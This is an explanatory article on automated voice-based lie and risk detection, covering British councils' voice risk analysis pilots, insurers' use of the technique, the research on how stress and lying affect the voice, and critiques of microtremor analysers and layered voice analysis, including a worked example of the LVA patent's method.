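# Inferring deception or risk from a caller's voice: how the methods work, how valid they are, and what happened when insurers and welfare offices used them

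## What voice scoring claims to do and what would make it valid

Voice scoring is any automatic judgement of a speaker's honesty, emotion, stress or risk from the sound of their voice. Companies have sold machines for this since the 1970s. Insurers and welfare offices began using them in the 2000s, mainly to decide which telephone claims to pay immediately and which to investigate.

*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how these calls worked when British councils tried the method on housing benefit claims between 2007 and 2009. The claimant first sent in a paper form. An officer then rang, after some warning, and began with questions that nobody had reason to lie about, such as name and address. The software used these answers to set a baseline for the claimant's normal pitch and tone, a step called calibration. The officer then followed a fixed script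 about income, savings and any partner's money. If the software rated an answer as high risk, a message flashed on the officer's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. The script left no room to challenge the answer, so the officer read out the next question.

At the end of the call, the officer put the claimant on hold and reviewed the marks. A low-risk call needed no further checks. A high-risk call could lead to a second, freer conversation, a request for documents or a formal interview. These enquiries could result in a refused claim, reveal a change in circumstances or prove that the claimant had told the truth. Officers never judged the risk by the beep alone, but also considered stalling, nervous laughter, aggression and their own experience of benefit claims.

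The software behind that beep belonged to a line of products then more than thirty years old. In the early 1970s the American company Dektor brought out the Psychological Stress Evaluator, which its makers said could pick up stress from tiny tremors in the voice. The company's patent, *Physiological response analysis method and apparatus* (Bell, Ford and McQuiston, 1976), describes a method of detecting stress from the voice. American police forces later bought a successor, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA). The Israeli company Nemesysco, which the technology news site Verdict dates to 2000, developed layered voice analysis (LVA), which counts small shapes in the digitised sound wave and labels the counts as emotions or deception. LVA had reached insurers' call centres by 2003 (Claims Journal, *V Unveils Call Center Solution for Detecting Fraudulent Workers’ Comp*), and the British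 councils used it under the name voice risk analysis (VRA), with a script and an operator's judgement added. In the 2010s researchers began training machine-learning models on labelled recordings. Some callers now speak to voice agents, AI systems that conduct a telephone conversation themselves. The American agency eHealth gave calls to such agents when it was short of staff for its busiest season (Vartabedian, 2026, *A health insurance agency’s journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent*). In insurance, according to Fox Business' *Marine veteran turns Iraq War lessons into fraud-fighting tech*, the Californian company Clearspeed runs automated calls that ask a person a few yes-or-no questions and flag possible risk in the voice.

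### From the lie to the decision

If the beep comes when the claimant says she has no savings, six things must be true for it to be useful to the officer.

1. Lying puts the speaker into a distinct mental or bodily state. There is something in this. Vrij and Fisher, in *Unraveling the misconception about deception and nervous behavior*, accept research in which liars felt more nervous than truth-tellers.
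2. The state changes the voice. Feeling nervous and showing it are separate matters, and Vrij and Fisher argue that the step from nervous feelings to visible behaviour is missing. The voice needs evidence of its own.
3. The change survives the telephone line. Eriksson and Lacerda (2007), in *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, point out that the room, the microphone and the recording system all alter the signal, and that digitisation then replaces the continuous wave with an approximation. Council staff told Adams and colleagues that background noise could set off the beeps.
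4. The software measures that change. A device can fail here even if the theory behind it is right: Eriksson and Lacerda cite a laboratory test in which one tremor analyser hardly responded to tremor that engineers had built into the sound.
5. Lying caused the change, and nothing else did.
6. The score leads to a better decision than the officer would have made without it. After its pilots the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that runs British welfare, DWP for short, "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently" with benefit claims.

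The same argument applies to the polygraph, the older lie detector that records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the main American scientific review of the subject, holds that the test is only as sound as the evidence for every inferential step. Good evidence for one step does not support the others. For instance, evidence that muscles tense under stress and raise the pitch of the voice supports the second proposition on the list but not the fifth.

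Most of the problems are with the fifth. The National Research Council lists stress, fear, guilt, anger, excitement and anxiety about detection as possible causes of the bodily reactions that a polygraph picks up. Eriksson and Lacerda think nobody can currently tell the stress of lying from other stress by any method.

Calibration deals with part of this problem. Because the software compares the claimant with herself, a naturally high or shaky voice should not count against her. But calibration cannot correct for differences between the questions. An honest person may well sound more tense when asked about her savings than about her address, because money depends on the first answer and not the second. Polygraph examiners have long known of this difficulty, and in one common format they ask comparison questions meant to worry innocent people, so that an honest person has something to react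 to besides the accusation. The councils' opening questions were neutral and so lacked this safeguard.

### The terms of a fair test

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Software that detects fear accurately is still not a valid lie detector. The National Research Council distinguishes criterion validity, or accuracy, which is how well the results match the truth, from construct validity, which is the support for the theory of why the test works. Reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same result when repeated. A program that flagged every deep voice would be highly reliable but useless for detecting lies. Usage in the field varies, and Eriksson and Lacerda apply the phrase "reliability tests" to trials that the Council would class as tests of accuracy.

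Eriksson and Lacerda also disagree with the Council about what a seller has to prove. They hold that a voice machine with no working principle deserves no further trials, just as nobody needs an experiment on how precisely horoscopes predict events. The Council allows that a test without a well-supported theory might still prove accurate enough to be useful in some settings, but adds that accuracy in one setting gives little assurance about another unless a theory explains the result. The Council's rule seems better here because it lets a secret or machine-learned method qualify on performance alone, provided it is tested on the kind of callers, questions and telephone lines that the buyer has in mind.

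Any such trial needs ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether each speaker lied, which is rare outside the laboratory. One good example comes from a jail in Oklahoma, where researchers asked 319 recently arrested men about their drug use, ran CVSA or LVA on the answers and then tested the men's urine. *Voice Stress Analysis* (National Institute of Justice, 2008) reports the results, and the figures below for the remaining terms come from those results.

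| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of liars that the test flags | The two programs flagged an average of 15% of the false answers |
| Specificity | Share of truthful people that the test clears | They cleared an average of 91.5% of the truthful ones |
| AUC | Probability that a random liar scores higher than a random truth-teller; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | At 0.8, a person who picks the higher scorer from each such pair finds the liar eight times in ten |
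| Base rate | Share of all the people tested who are in fact lying | 14% of the men lied about recent drug use |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are in fact lying | Among 1,000 men with these rates, 21 liars and 73 truthful men would set off the flag, so 22% |

The 73 truthful men in the last row are false positives, though sellers do not always use that term in the usual way. When the British insurer esure brought in VRA for theft claims, it promised to treat a high-risk result only as a reason to look for hard evidence. Out-Law News' *Insurance claims line detects stress to fight fraud* reports that esure therefore said false positives would "never occur", but esure was using the term to mean genuine claims turned down. By the usual definition, every honest customer whom the software sends for investigation is a false positive, even if the insurer later pays the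 claim.

A bare accuracy percentage can also mislead. If 2% of callers are lying, a system that never flags anyone is right 98% of the time. AUC avoids this problem because it does not depend on the base rate.

The base rate is hard to find out. The best British figures for welfare come from DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, for which a specialist team checks a sample of claims. A ministerial statement of May 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), puts overpayment through fraud at 2.2% of spending for 2025–26. The share of claimants who lie may be higher or lower, because a few large frauds or many small ones could produce that figure.

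### Arousal, emotion, deception and risk

Much of the confusion about these products comes from sellers using four words almost interchangeably. Arousal is bodily activation from any source. Emotion is a particular feeling, such as fear or grief. Deception is an attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. Risk is the chance that a claim will cost more than it should, and it is a property of the claim rather than of the speaker.

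An honest claimant with a sound claim may have a pounding heart because she fears the council will stop her rent money. People who had not yet been through a VRA call told Adams and colleagues that they expected their nerves to get them marked as high risk. A man making a false burglary claim to his insurer may be calm if he has rehearsed his story and does not expect anyone to check it. An article on the academic news site The Conversation observes that liars often show no rise in arousal, either because they do not fear discovery or because they can control themselves.

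A claim can be at risk of overpayment even when the claimant is honest. If a claimant misreads a question and leaves a small pension off the form, the council will overpay her, but she has not lied and has no reason to sound as if she had. Such errors are not trivial. According to the May 2026 statement, overpayments through claimant error were 0.6% of benefit spending, and overpayments through officials' own errors, which no claimant's voice could reveal, were another 0.4%.

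Someone who has run upstairs to reach the phone is physically aroused without feeling much emotion. A burglary victim may be sad and speak in a flat, quiet voice. A caller who says she is alone while a friend listens in has lied, but the lie has no bearing on what she is owed.

Sellers move freely between these ideas. ADO-Tech's *About Layered Voice Analysis (LVA)* promises to detect "genuine emotions" such as joy, anger and embarrassment, and lists insurance and fraud detection among the uses. According to a description of the same technology on FutureCIO, the emotional measures, suitably combined, identify "deceptive intentions". A system that can detect emotions does not necessarily detect deception.

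Clearspeed prefers the word "risk". Writing for the company in *How Clearspeed differs from the polygraph*, Ng-See-Quan (2025) says that its product "does not measure truthfulness, detect deception, or understand intent", and that it does not work from stress or emotion either. Yet in *Can artificial intelligence enable trust?*, a Deutsche Bank profile from March 2022, chief executive Alex Martin said that an inaccurate answer sets off "a neurophysiological reaction that manifests in speech", which "translates to risk". This is the familiar sequence from false answer to bodily reaction to voice. It is also hard to see what a caller would be reacting to if she gave an inaccurate answer without knowing it.

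A company could reasonably say that certain sounds in a voice go with insurance claims that later prove bad, without claiming to know what the speaker feels or intends. Testing this would mean checking whether those sounds do go with bad claims. But Clearspeed's *Insurance* page offers insurers a reading of fraud risk, and fraud by definition involves dishonesty. So the ground truth for a fraud score has to include whether the customer was dishonest, whatever the seller calls the output.

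### Three technologies that voice scoring resembles

Voice authentication compares a caller's voice with a sample the company already holds. It checks the caller's identity, so a genuine policyholder can pass and still invent a burglary. Insurers treat authentication and voice stress analysis differently. *Speaking of a new and better way* (McHenry, 2022), published on Clearspeed's own site, contrasts the good reception of caller authentication with doubts about voice stress, including its "questionable accuracy".

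Synthetic speech detection checks whether a human being is speaking. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) reports that demand for it is growing because AI callers can now pass for customers and tie up a company's lines. Clearspeed's *Frequently asked questions* lists this ability alongside the risk score. Even a detector that worked perfectly would not show an insurer whether a caller is honest, because an artificial voice can report a real theft.

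The third is checking the words of a claim against records. If a claimant says she has no savings and a bank statement shows an account, the contradiction would be just as plain if she had typed her answer. A convenient test for any product is therefore to replace the audio with a transcript and see what still works. Speech recognition passes this test, including the kind in DWP's *Conversational Platform*, which asks callers why they are ringing and routes them accordingly, but a voice score cannot be calculated from a transcript.

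Real calls combine voice analysis with scripted questions, so it is hard to tell which one exposed a false claim. Adams and colleagues interviewed council staff, who thought the telephone and the script did more than the beeps to make claimants disclose something important. When a VRA call did expose a false claim, the questions and answers may have been enough to do so without the voice analysis.

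## What lying and stress do to the voice

A voice score is based only on the pitch, loudness, timing and roughness of a caller's voice, which a transcript leaves out. It can therefore reveal a lie only if lying changes how the caller breathes, tenses her larynx or paces her speech.

The larynx, or voice box, sits at the top of the windpipe and holds two folds of muscle and soft tissue. To speak, a person draws the folds together and pushes air up from the lungs. Pressure builds until it blows the folds apart, a puff of air escapes, and the folds spring back together. This happens about 120 times a second in a typical man and about 200 times in a typical woman. The throat, mouth and nose then shape the resulting buzz into vowels and voiced consonants. Sounds such as "s" and "f" do not use this vibration.

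Fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, is the number of cycles of vocal fold vibration per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A small muscle raises it by stretching the folds. Jitter is the average difference in length between neighbouring cycles, as a percentage of the average cycle length. At 100 Hz, a cycle lasts 10 milliseconds, so a jitter of 0.5% means that neighbouring cycles differ by about 0.05 milliseconds on average. Shimmer is the same calculation for the height of the cycles, which corresponds to loudness. Speech rate is the number of words or syllables per second. Pauses can be silent or filled with an "um".

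Some of these measures are harder to take over the telephone than others. An ordinary line samples the voice 8,000 times a second, or once every 0.125 milliseconds, so software has to estimate jitter from differences smaller than the gap between samples. Pauses last hundreds of milliseconds, so they are easy to measure.

### What stress does

Stress can plausibly change the voice. When people feel threatened, the autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's involuntary functions, speeds up the heart, alters breathing and tenses muscles, which affects the vocal folds. *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* (Schewski, Magimai Doss and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 studies of healthy adults, excluding any that used actors, and found the most consistent results for pitch.

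| Measure | Most common result under stress | Results that differ, including those for fear and anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Rose in 15 of 19 studies | No consistent rise in the other four, one of which found a fall |
| Jitter | No change in most studies | Fell in one laboratory test |
| Shimmer | No change in most studies | Fell in two studies; rose in people confined together for 14 days |
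| Speech rate | No change in three studies | Rose during an oral exam and in one laboratory test |
| Pauses | More and longer during public speaking and mental arithmetic | Fewer and shorter in people reading frightening stories |

Schewski and colleagues rated nearly a third of the studies as low in quality. Only 20 of the 39 studies included a bodily measure or a questionnaire to check that the participants were stressed, angry or under mental strain.

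Some of the disagreement may come from lumping together different kinds of distress. Kappen, Vanhollebeke and colleagues (2024), in *Acoustic and prosodic speech features reflect physiological stress*, gave the same people two unpleasant tasks on different days. One was a computer ball game in which the other players left the participant out, and the other was difficult mental arithmetic with unflattering comparisons to other people. Participants described a picture aloud after each task and after a harmless version of it.

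The arithmetic made people sweat more and feel stressed. It also raised their pitch (d = 0.52), sped up their speech (d = 1.03) and lowered their jitter (d = −0.62), but did not reliably change shimmer. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The ball game put people in a worse mood but had no reliable effect on any voice measure. Kappen and colleagues conclude that the voice responds to bodily stress and not to bad mood alone. Their data support this well for speech rate but less clearly for pitch, because the plausible range for the ball game's effect on pitch (−0.20 to 0.50) overlaps the range for the arithmetic (0.15 to 0.90).

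People's voices also react differently to stress. When five people worked together to defuse a bomb in a computer game, pitch rose in four of them. In a 1968 experiment with arithmetic under time pressure, the same voice measures rose in some speakers and fell in others. Recorded calls between a New York power system operator and his superior before a blackout show no common trend, although listeners associated higher and more variable pitch with stress. Loudness usually rises under stress, but in the conference study *Exploring the ‘White Coat Effect’* (2025), a standard social stress test made people speak more quietly on average.

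Part of the variation has a biological explanation. In *Individual differences in cortisol stress response predict increases in voice pitch*, Pisanski, Nowak and Sorokowski (2016) studied people facing a real exam and found that pitch rose more in those whose cortisol, a stress hormone, responded more strongly. Someone whose cortisol responds little to an exam is therefore likely to show little rise in pitch, even when the result matters a lot to them.

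The change in pitch also depends on the emotion. According to Hollien's *Vocal indicators of psychological stress* (1980), anger and fear seem to raise pitch, while grief, contempt and indifference seem to lower it. Hollien therefore wanted examiners to compare each speaker with a neutral recording of the same person, which is roughly what the councils' calibration questions were for. But a neutral recording shows only the caller's pitch when she is calm. To learn whether it rises or falls when she is afraid, the insurer would need a recording of her under known stress.

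### What lying does

*Cues to Deception* (2003), the standard synthesis of research on lying, by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined results on 158 possible signs, from fidgeting to vagueness. Of the 50 signs that at least six studies had examined, only 14 differed reliably between liars and truth-tellers. Two of the 14 were in the sound of the voice. Liars spoke at a slightly higher pitch (d = 0.21) and sounded slightly more tense (d = 0.26). Speech rate and pauses did not differ reliably overall.

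These effects are small. If men's average pitch has a standard deviation of 20 Hz, a d of 0.21 is about 4 Hz, a little over half a semitone for a man speaking at 120 Hz. This effect is also less than half that of stressful arithmetic on pitch.

In *Paraverbal indicators of deception*, Sporer and Schwandt (2006) analysed studies of nine aspects of how people speak. When every study counted equally, four were related to lying. Liars had a higher pitch, took longer to answer, made more speech errors and gave shorter messages. When larger studies counted for more, only two remained reliably related to lying. The effects also varied with the content of the lie, the time to prepare it and the liar's motivation, and Sporer and Schwandt warned practitioners to be careful about using such signs.

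They thought the mental work of constructing a lie best explained the pattern. This is a problem for fraud detection because remembering also takes mental work. An honest claimant trying to recall when she closed a savings account may hesitate as long as someone inventing the date.

Newer evidence also suggests that timing is a better cue to lying than pitch, at least for low-stakes lies. In *Speech timing cues reveal deceptive speech in social deduction board games* (2022), researchers recorded people playing games that require some players to lie. Lies were about twice as likely as truths to contain a silent pause, and the pauses were 76% longer. Lies were also nearly three times as likely to contain an "um" or "uh". Lying had no measurable effect on average pitch or pitch variation. The pause results do not fit well with the older finding of no general difference in pauses. A game in which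 players must improvise may well produce more hesitation than a prepared insurance claim.

The published effects may also be too large. Timothy Luke argued in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that small studies and selective publication have inflated many of them, and his simulations suggest that real cues often cannot be distinguished from flukes in this literature. Suppose that lying raises pitch by d = 0.2, and that a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the observed d is at least 0.64. If journals print mainly significant results, the average published effect will be at least three times the true one. *Cues to Deception* included many non-significant results, so its averages should be less inflated, but they may still be too high.

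### What a small effect means for one caller

An effect size describes the difference between group averages, but an insurer has to judge one caller at a time. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the effect size d converts into an AUC.

1. Let truth-tellers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Liars' scores then have mean d and standard deviation 1.
2. Pick one liar and one truth-teller at random and subtract the truth-teller's score from the liar's. On average the difference is d.
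3. Variances add when independent quantities are subtracted, so the difference has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2.
4. The liar scores higher whenever the difference is above zero. The probability of this, which is the AUC, is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x.

For vocal tension, the effect size d = 0.26 gives an AUC of Φ(0.26/√2) = 0.57. In 100 random pairs of a liar and a truth-teller, the liar would sound more tense in about 57, where chance would give 50. For pitch, the AUC is 0.56.

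Classifiers can do better by combining cues, but only if the cues carry different information. With n independent cues of equal size, the combined d is √n times the d of one cue. An AUC of 0.8 requires a d of 1.19, which would take about 21 independent cues as strong as vocal tension. Pitch and vocal tension are unlikely to be independent, since tightening the vocal folds affects both.

Human listeners do about as well as a single cue. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled judgments from 24,483 people, who were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Under the same bell-curve assumption, 54% accuracy corresponds to a d of about 0.20 and an AUC of 0.56. People did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, which gives some support to listening for deception.

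The 54% also depends on the proportion of statements that are lies. Experiments in this field usually present equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis, examines this convention. If only one statement in ten were a lie, the same listeners would be right about 60% of the time without being any better at detecting lies, because they mostly believe people.

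*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared the signs that make people suspect a lie with the signs that accompany real lies. The two sets overlapped a good deal, and the paper concluded that people detect lies poorly mainly because the real signs are weak, rather than because they attend to the wrong ones. Software could analyse the same signs more consistently than people do, but it would still face that limit.

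### The microtremor theory

Software could escape the limit if the voice carried a strong signal that people cannot hear. Dektor, the maker of the Psychological Stress Evaluator, believed that it did. Muscles tremble slightly when they hold a position, and the physiologist Olof Lippold measured this tremor at 8 to 12 Hz in finger and limb muscles. Dektor theorized that the muscles of the voice tremble too, that this makes the pitch waver too slightly to hear, and that stress suppresses the tremor. An unusually steady voice would then indicate stress.

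The theory is therefore correct only if there is a tremor in the larynx, and a tremor in the finger does not establish that. Thomas Shipp and Krzysztof Izdebski looked for a tremor in the larynx in a 1981 paper, which the American Polygraph Association (2002) reprinted in a special journal issue on voice stress. The association's members compete with voice stress analysts for work, but the paper first appeared in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*.

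Shipp and Izdebski placed fine wire electrodes in two laryngeal muscles of one young man, including the muscle that stretches the vocal folds to raise pitch. Two hours later, when he was used to the wires and speaking easily, they recorded the muscles' activity while he held a vowel. They also recorded his biceps as he held his forearm at a right angle, to check that their equipment could detect ordinary tremor. One second of the biceps signal showed a clear peak at 9 Hz, but the laryngeal signals showed no regular rhythm between 1 and 20 Hz.

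Recordings from one man cannot settle whether people in general have the tremor in their larynx. If 95% of people had it, a researcher who chose one person at random would still get someone without it one time in twenty. The recordings were also short and covered only two muscles. But the man was relaxed, which is when the theory predicts a tremor. Sellers of the machines also need nearly everyone to have the tremor, because a machine would always read a person without it as stressed, even when calm.

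In 1976 Gideon Inbar and Gideon Eden reported rhythms of 10 to 20 Hz while people held a vowel, but Robert McGlone and Harry Hollien found evidence against the tremor explanation. Shipp and Izdebski objected that Inbar and Eden had used electrodes on the skin of the neck, which may pick up muscles outside the larynx. The rhythms were also related to the third formant, a resonance that depends mostly on the shape of the mouth and throat and little on the larynx. The wire electrodes give better evidence, though from a very small sample.

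Even if the tremor exists, ordinary speech leaves little time to measure it. One cycle at 10 Hz lasts 100 milliseconds, and many speech sounds are shorter than that. In a stretch of sound lasting T seconds, an analyst can distinguish two frequencies only if they are at least about 1/T Hz apart. For a 100-millisecond vowel, that limit is 10 Hz, so an analyst could not tell a tremor at 8 Hz from one at 14 Hz. A "no" lasting a third of a second lowers the limit to 3 Hz, but in that time the speaker's intonation changes the pitch by much more than any inaudible tremor would. Similarly, Shipp and Izdebski found that the activity of the muscles changed too fast during conversation for them to analyse.

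A voice can vary slowly. Ten opera singers recorded in the same study had vibrato that averaged between 5 and 6 Hz, but vibrato is audible and slower than the tremor in Dektor's theory.

A device built on microtremor might still work. In a 1979 paper in the same special issue, Malcolm Brenner and colleagues pointed out that small disturbances of pitch might be related to stress through some other mechanism. That is possible, but it gives up the specific theory behind the device, so only tests of the device can show whether it responds to something useful.

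### Would higher stakes make lies easier to hear?

Most of the evidence on lying comes from volunteers who lose little or nothing if caught. A person caught making a false claim may lose the money and face prosecution. Higher stakes should cause more fear, and therefore larger changes in the voice. This is the best argument for expecting voice analysis to work better on real claims than in the laboratory.

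DePaulo and colleagues found larger differences between liars and truth-tellers when people were motivated to succeed and when the lie concealed wrongdoing. The effect of motivation was stronger when people's self-image was at stake than when they stood to gain money, so it is hard to say how far it applies to insurance claims. One explanation for the effect of motivation, given in *Nonverbal cues to deception* (2024), a mock-crime study with Chinese participants, is that highly motivated liars concentrate on controlling their words and have less control over everything else.

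Researchers studying real high-stakes lies usually cannot verify when someone is lying. In *Suspects, Lies, and Videotape* (2002), Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull analysed police interviews with 16 suspects, using only passages where forensic evidence or reliable witnesses showed whether the suspect was lying. When they lied, the suspects paused for longer and blinked less, but did not show the nervous fidgeting that people expect of liars. The longer pauses fit the theory that lying takes mental effort better than the idea that fear shakes the voice. The sample is too small to yield a dependable effect size, and all the suspects came from cases with unusually good evidence.

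In 1973, Gordon Barland recorded 14 criminal suspects during polygraph tests and ran the tapes through the Psychological Stress Evaluator. The polygraph examiner had judged all 14 to be lying. Barland's voice scores agreed with the polygraph for eight and were inconclusive for the other six. One of the machine's inventors, who scored the charts without knowing the cases, called 11 of the 14 deceptive. In a separate low-stress experiment, people lied about a number they had chosen. The analyst's first guess was right for one of 16 people, when about three would be expected by chance.

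Barland suggested that stress may have to reach a certain level before the voice changes reliably, and the contrast between the two experiments is consistent with that. The 14 cases are much weaker evidence about lying, because independent evidence fully confirmed the examiner's verdict in only six of them. The examiner had also judged none of the suspects truthful, so a machine that called every suspect a liar would have had a perfect score. Barland said the important question was whether the voice followed the arousal that the polygraph recorded, not whether every verdict was right. According to Brenner and colleagues, the machine later failed to separate liars from truth-tellers in Barland's larger field experiment of 1975.

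A more basic weakness of the argument from high stakes is that an honest claimant also has a lot to lose. Bond and DePaulo found that people who are motivated to be believed look more deceptive. The d in the AUC formula is the gap between liars and truth-tellers divided by the spread within each group. If the fear of losing a claim raises everybody's pitch by the same amount, d doesn't change. If it raises some people's pitch far more than others', as the cortisol results suggest, the spread grows and d falls. Higher stakes help a voice score only if they frighten liars much more than they frighten honest people. For an AUC of 0.8, d would have to be more than four times the value that DePaulo and colleagues found for vocal tension.

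## Voice stress analysers and layered voice analysis: how they work and how they tested

Nearly all the independent testing has been of two kinds of machine. Voice stress analysers such as the CVSA draw a chart of each answer for an examiner to read, and their makers say they work by detecting microtremors. Layered voice analysis (LVA) produces labels such as "high stress" or "untruthful" and is not based on a theory of tremor. A patent and some laboratory work show roughly what each one computes.

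### How a voice stress analyser draws its chart

Bill Ford, one of the three retired army officers who founded Dektor, invented the Psychological Stress Evaluator. *Investigation and Evaluation of Voice Stress Analysis Technology* (Haddad, Walter and colleagues, 2001), a study by an American air force laboratory, describes how it worked. Ford taped a voice and played the tape back at a third or a quarter of its normal speed. He passed the sound through several low-pass filters, which let slow variations through and block fast ones, and fed the result to a strip-chart recorder like those hospitals use for heart traces. At a quarter of normal speed, a 10 Hz tremor becomes a 2.5 Hz one, which a moving pen can follow easily.

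Later machines do the filtering in software. The National Institute for Truth Verification, a private company, has sold the CVSA since the late 1980s. A relaxed answer should produce a chart shaped like an upside-down V, and a stressed answer one shaped like an upside-down U with a flat top. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) describes 59 hours of examiner training, including 16 on reading charts and 15 on interviewing and interrogation.

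They also reproduce an examination by the police in Barling, Arkansas. The examiner mixed questions about stolen checks with harmless ones, such as whether they were in Arkansas, and told the suspect to lie about ever having broken the speed limit, which gave the examiner a chart of a lie to compare with the others. The company teaches examiners to run the questions at least twice, never to base the result on the first chart, and to have a second examiner read the charts without knowing the case.

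The sellers give conflicting explanations of the chart. Dektor held that stress suppresses the tremor. The CVSA's maker said on its website in 2007 that lying causes "an inaudible increase in the Micro tremor's frequency", while the CVSA manual describes a loss of frequency modulation under stress. A machine designed to detect a faster tremor would not necessarily detect a suppressed one, or vice versa.

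Haddad and colleagues tested whether such machines respond to tremor. They generated tones at 80 and 160 Hz, to stand in for the pitch of a voice, and made the pitch waver by 1 to 25 Hz, between once and 25 times a second. They played the tones to the Diogenes Lantern, a voice stress analyser, and the Vericator, an LVA product. If the Lantern measured microtremor, its chart should have changed as the rate of wavering moved into and out of the 8 to 12 Hz band, but it barely changed. A tone that wavered by 1 Hz once a second gave much the same result as one that wavered by 4 Hz 25 times a second. The Vericator rejected the tones alone because it detected no voice. When the researchers added a woman's voice, the Vericator showed a spike whenever the tone came in, but the size and speed of the wavering made little difference.

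Late in the project they worked out that the Lantern tracks changes in the energy of the speech signal between 20 and 40 Hz. They wrote a program to do the same, and its charts matched the Lantern's. They suggested that stress might affect this energy because, when the muscles of the vocal tract tighten, the voice may start and stop abruptly, with little variation in between, whereas a relaxed voice builds to a peak and tails off. That would explain the flat-topped and pointed charts without involving a tremor.

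So the device may respond to a real feature of speech, though not the one its sellers describe. But how a voice starts and stops also depends on the word. "Yes" ends in a hiss and "no" ends in a vowel, so their charts probably differ even when both answers are true.

How speech is recorded can also affect the result. Haddad and colleagues recorded 60 utterances on a computer, a digital tape and a cassette at the same time. The charts agreed unless the cassette recorder's level was set wrongly, which cut off, or clipped, the peaks of the sound wave. Clipping changed the Lantern's chart, and the Vericator could label the same clipped recording true on one run and false on another.

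### How LVA gets from a sound wave to a label

Liberman's US patent *Apparatus and methods for detecting emotions*, granted in 2003, describes the LVA method in enough detail to follow by hand.

1. Record the voice digitally. Liberman suggests 11,000 samples a second at 8 bits, so that each sample is a whole number between about −127 and 127. Cut the recording into pieces of, say, half a second.
2. Find the part of each piece that is loud enough to be speech, and amplify it to fill the whole range.
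3. Count the "thorns". A thorn is three neighbouring samples of which the middle one is higher or lower than both the others, however slightly. Thorns in very quiet sound do not count.
4. Count the "plateaus". A plateau is a run of 3 to 20 samples in which each differs from the next by less than a threshold, for which Liberman suggests 5 units.
5. Calibrate by doing this for several pieces, perhaps five, while the speaker is calm and truthful.
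6. Do it again for the answers that matter, and turn the differences from the baseline into labels.

Suppose ten successive samples are 20, 34, 28, 45, 60, 62, 63, 61, 48 and 59. At 11,000 samples a second, they cover less than a thousandth of a second. The 34 and the 63 are higher than both their neighbours, though the 63 only slightly. The 28 and the 48 are lower than both of theirs. All four are thorns. The samples 60, 62, 63 and 61 form a plateau four samples long because the wave never moves by more than 2 units from one to the next.

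The program works with four numbers. Eriksson and Lacerda set the definitions in the patent beside the meanings that the Vericator gave its users.

| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example | Meaning given to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPT | Thorns per sample | 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 | Emotional stress |
| SPJ | Plateaus per sample | 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 | Cognitive stress |
| AVJ | Average plateau length | 4 samples | Thinking |
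| JQ | Standard error of plateau length | None, because there is only one plateau | Global stress |

The program then combines the differences from the baseline into scores. A score for lying of up to 50 means untruthful, 50 to 60 means sarcasm or humour, 60 to 130 means truthful, 130 to 170 means inaccuracy or exaggeration, and over 170 means untruthful. Eriksson and Lacerda found no justification for these ranges.

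The baseline also moves during the test. The program adjusts the range of variation it counts as normal when an answer differs greatly from the baseline, and becomes more sensitive when an answer hardly differs. The same answer can therefore get a different score depending on the caller's earlier answers. A long run of unremarkable answers would make the software more likely to react to the next one.

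### Are the counts and the labels arbitrary?

Eriksson and Lacerda argue that thorns and plateaus are largely products of digitisation. The number in a recording depends on the sampling rate, how finely the recorder measures each sample and the program's threshold.

At half the sampling rate, the recorder would keep every other one of the ten samples. Starting from the first, it would keep 20, 28, 60, 63 and 48, which contain one thorn and no plateau. Starting from the second, it would keep 34, 45, 62, 61 and 59, which contain one thorn and one plateau. The plateau rate would change from 0.1 per sample to either 0 or 0.2, depending on the starting point. Over the thousands of samples in a half-second of speech, the effect of the starting point would mostly average out, but the effect of the sampling rate would not.

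Calibration partly protects LVA here. The baseline and the later answers pass through the same equipment, so any effect that stays constant throughout the call should largely cancel out, but effects that change during the call do not. Because the program amplifies each piece to fill the range, a knock against the phone that made a click four times as loud as the speech would leave the speech at a quarter of its usual size. The ten samples would become 5, 9, 7, 11, 15, 16, 16, 15, 12 and 15. No step would then be as large as 5 units, so all ten would form a single plateau. The average plateau length, which underlies the "thinking" score, would rise from 4 to 10.

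Thorns have some connection with the sound, as Eriksson and Lacerda accept. A thorn is a point where the wave changes direction. A smooth 100 Hz hum changes direction twice in every 110 samples, or about 0.02 thorns per sample. In pure hiss, where each sample is random, any three neighbouring samples are equally likely to come in any of six orders. The middle sample is the highest in two of these orders and the lowest in another two, so there are about 0.67 thorns per sample. The thorn count therefore mostly measures how much hiss there is. An honest answer full of "s" sounds will have more thorns than one made up of vowels, and so will an answer given next to a running tap, if the noise is loud enough to register.

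The patent also does not explain why the thorn count should stand for emotional stress and not, for example, global stress. Eriksson and Lacerda rebuilt the calculations in mathematical software and ran them on an interview with a well-known Swedish politician. The politician came out as untruthful, with low stress, normal excitement and less thinking than during calibration. When they changed which measure went with which label, the politician came out as truthful and under high stress, which was just as believable. They compare this to a horoscope, in which a mixture of vague statements will seem to suit almost anybody. Nemesysco's technology also appeared in a "love detector", and Eriksson and Lacerda suggest that making one requires little more than renaming the outputs.

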